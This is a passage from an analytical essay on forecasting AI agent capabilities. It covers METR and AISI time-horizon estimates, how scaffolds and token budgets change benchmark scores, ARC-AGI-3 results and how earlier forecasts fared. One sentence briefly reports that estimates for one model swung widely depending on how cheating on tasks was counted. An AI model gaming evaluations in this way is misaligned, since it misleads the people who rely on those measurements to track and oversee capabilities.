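|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

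The top row is less reassuring than it looks, because METR reused its old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in the new fit instead of re-estimating them. The growth rate since 2023 rose by about 26%. The new setup lowered the estimated horizons of older models (by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4) and raised those of newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5), which is the kind of error in trend described above.

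The tasks, rather than the software, were probably responsible. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was longer in Inspect (164 minutes, compared with 122 in Vivaria). On the new tasks, three models had nearly the same horizon in both. This is good evidence that switching between two reasonable setups doesn't change the trend much, but METR didn't compare a weak setup with a strong one.

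METR also tries to keep its setup up to date with new models. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold for each new model on a small set of development tasks, fixes spurious failures, and checks afterwards whether the budget was large enough. If this works, *k* stays near 1 as models change. AISI's fixed cap makes old and new models easier to compare, but it lets *k* grow if newer models can use more tokens.

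Critics argued in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* that METR's chart had understated the abilities of the best agents ever since Claude Code and Codex appeared in 2025. They corrected the post after learning of the null result in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). Their complaint about long tasks still stands, and METR's staff agree with it. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its new suite that take eight hours or more.

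METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. For example, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's rule of leaving models above 16 hours out of the fit, but this probably makes the fitted trend too flat. As the frontier nears 16 hours, the rule removes models whose estimates happen to be high and keeps those whose estimates happen to be low.

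Other evidence also suggests that estimates agree more on how fast time horizons grow than on how long they are. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a separate machine-learning benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. Its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate of 12. At that doubling time, the gap equals about eight months of growth.

### Do scaffold gains shrink as models improve?

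If models learn to do what scaffolds used to do for them, *k* should fall over time. Scores measured with simple scaffolds would then catch up with what the best-equipped agents can do, so forecasts based on those scores would have too steep a trend.

On short repair tasks, the evidence mostly fits this. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared leaderboard scores on SWE-bench Verified for the same model in different scaffolds. The full-featured OpenHands scaffold scored 13.6 points higher than the minimal mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with Claude 4 Sonnet.

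Gains in points shrink near the top of any scale, so it helps to convert them into *k*. With the success curve used for time horizons, the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^β, so for tasks of similar length

*k* = (odds with the better scaffold / odds with the simple one)^(1/β).

If β is 1, OpenHands multiplied the horizon by about 1.8 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one, so the gain shrank on this scale too.

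Hu and colleagues' own runs on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks gave less clear results. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 points (8 tasks) with the strongest, but chance could explain that drop. Among DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for the middle ones, and 0.6 points for the strongest.

The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the work is longer and more open-ended. Only the newest models consistently did better there with OpenCode. On the full set of 200 programs, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that models may need less help with issue repair because developers have trained them heavily on it.

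Hu and colleagues also added individual features to mini-SWE-agent. File tools and specialised subagents helped most, while a module for shortening context lowered the two models' scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points. They attribute the loss to missing details, but agents with the module also took 41% and 62% fewer steps, so they may have stopped too early. A forecaster therefore can't assume that adding context management always makes *k* larger than 1. METR's trial of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also suggests this. METR's standard scaffold gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction appeared to do worse, though METR had spent much less time refining it and used a somewhat different set of tasks.

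Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. GAIA tests assistants on tasks that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, the gap between the best and worst of three scaffolds was 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, but 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5. These results contradict the prediction, but the three leading models differed too much from one another to establish that stronger models depend more on their scaffold. The Opus figure is also uncertain. It was 14 points when Starace counted runs that hit a software bug as failures, and the weakest scaffold used a different web tool from the other two.

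Whether scaffolds seem to matter less as models grow can depend on the measure used. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five scaffolds on models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The gap between the best and worst scaffold showed no clear trend with model size. Another measure declined, but only because the rival scaffolds improved, not because the scaffold under study became less useful.

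For token budgets, the evidence that *k* has grown is stronger, at least in cybersecurity. Newer models raise *k* by solving harder tasks, which often need long runs, but lower it by solving some tasks with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that in four of six benchmarks, newer models used significantly fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve, with the largest reduction in cybersecurity. However, AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens suggests that the harder tasks have had the larger effect on *k* in cybersecurity so far.

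Models may therefore be taking over some of what scaffolds provide and still benefit more from long runs. A model that writes better summaries during compaction needs less help from its scaffold, but it can also make better use of the extra steps that compaction allows. A single *k* for "better equipment" would hide the difference between these two effects.

### Extrapolating from scores near zero

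Scores on a hard benchmark can stay near zero while a model improves a great deal. With β = 1, doubling a model's horizon raises a 0.4% success rate on a task of fixed length to only 0.8%, but raises a 33% success rate to 50%. A forecaster who looks only at the score will see almost no change for a long time, then a sudden jump.

ARC-AGI-3 did this within months. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* lists the launch scores from March 2026, and two ARC Prize announcements, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and *Claude Opus 5* (2026), give the later records. The last two rows are the standard-scaffold results described earlier.

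| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or standard score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 |

The record score doubled about once a month between March and June. Extrapolating that exponential trend would have predicted about 5% in late July, a sixth of the actual score. A linear extrapolation would have predicted less than 3%.

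The benchmark's cap on actions made the jump steeper, because a model can improve a lot on a hard level before its score rises. If a model scores near zero with both a weak setup and a better one, forecasters can't estimate *k*.

A better scaffold can't explain the rise to 30.2%, because that official result came before ARC Prize's runs with the adapter. Opus 5 was either much better at the games or much better at writing down what it needed for the next turn.

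### How forecasts with stated assumptions fared

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published separate forecasts for weakly and well-equipped agents in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The weakly equipped agents used a simple scaffold with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens, which deleted the oldest messages when the context filled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, compared with 62.2% with the best public one. Pimpale and colleagues used models' release dates and their ratings in a public chatbot contest to predict that by January 2026 the best models would solve 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best ones.

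The low forecast was much too low. Claude 4 Opus, released in May 2025, scored 67.6% in mini-SWE-agent, according to leaderboard figures that Hu and colleagues collected. The comparison isn't exact, because mini-SWE-agent normally allows more steps than Pimpale and colleagues did. The high forecast was somewhat too high, since Anthropic reported 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The two forecasts implied that a 33-point gap would remain between simple and elaborate scaffolds, but adding a set of tools to mini-SWE-agent raised Claude 4 Opus's score by only 5.6 points. On this benchmark, the forecasters were right to separate the two cases but didn't foresee how quickly the gap would shrink.

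In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR forecast that OpenAI's models would have a 50% time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, a figure meant as a safety bound. METR judged that other scaffolds, including ones with automatic compaction, were unlikely to change its conclusions. In June, METR's usual method put GPT-5.6 Sol below the bound, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that the bound held.

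Another forecast relied on METR's setup and made no separate assumption about scaffolds. In January 2026, a researcher who later joined METR predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. A month later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), the researcher called the prediction much too conservative and raised the guess to more than 100 hours. METR's current suite can't show which guess was closer, because both are above 16 hours.

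AISI's forecasts were also too slow. In November 2025, it estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, even though they were limited to the same 2.5-million-token cap. AISI had said that the cap and its simple scaffold understated what models could do, but this can't explain why the forecasts were too slow, since a larger budget would have raised the horizons further.

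Changes in measurement can affect forecasts of AI progress. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to replace human programmers, which it defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included results for new models, revised judgements, and the switch to Time Horizon 1.1, which changed the measurements but not the models. The update doesn't separate their effects.

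For forecasts this far ahead, the shape of the trend can matter more than *k*. The METR author who defended the slope notes that one parameter in the AI Futures model, which controls how much growth speeds up, can move the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050. A level error with *k* = 7 would move it by about a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) supplements the horizons with evidence on how much AI speeds up work and on AI companies' revenue. Those measures have their own problems, but they reflect agents as people use them, with scaffolds and budgets the users choose.
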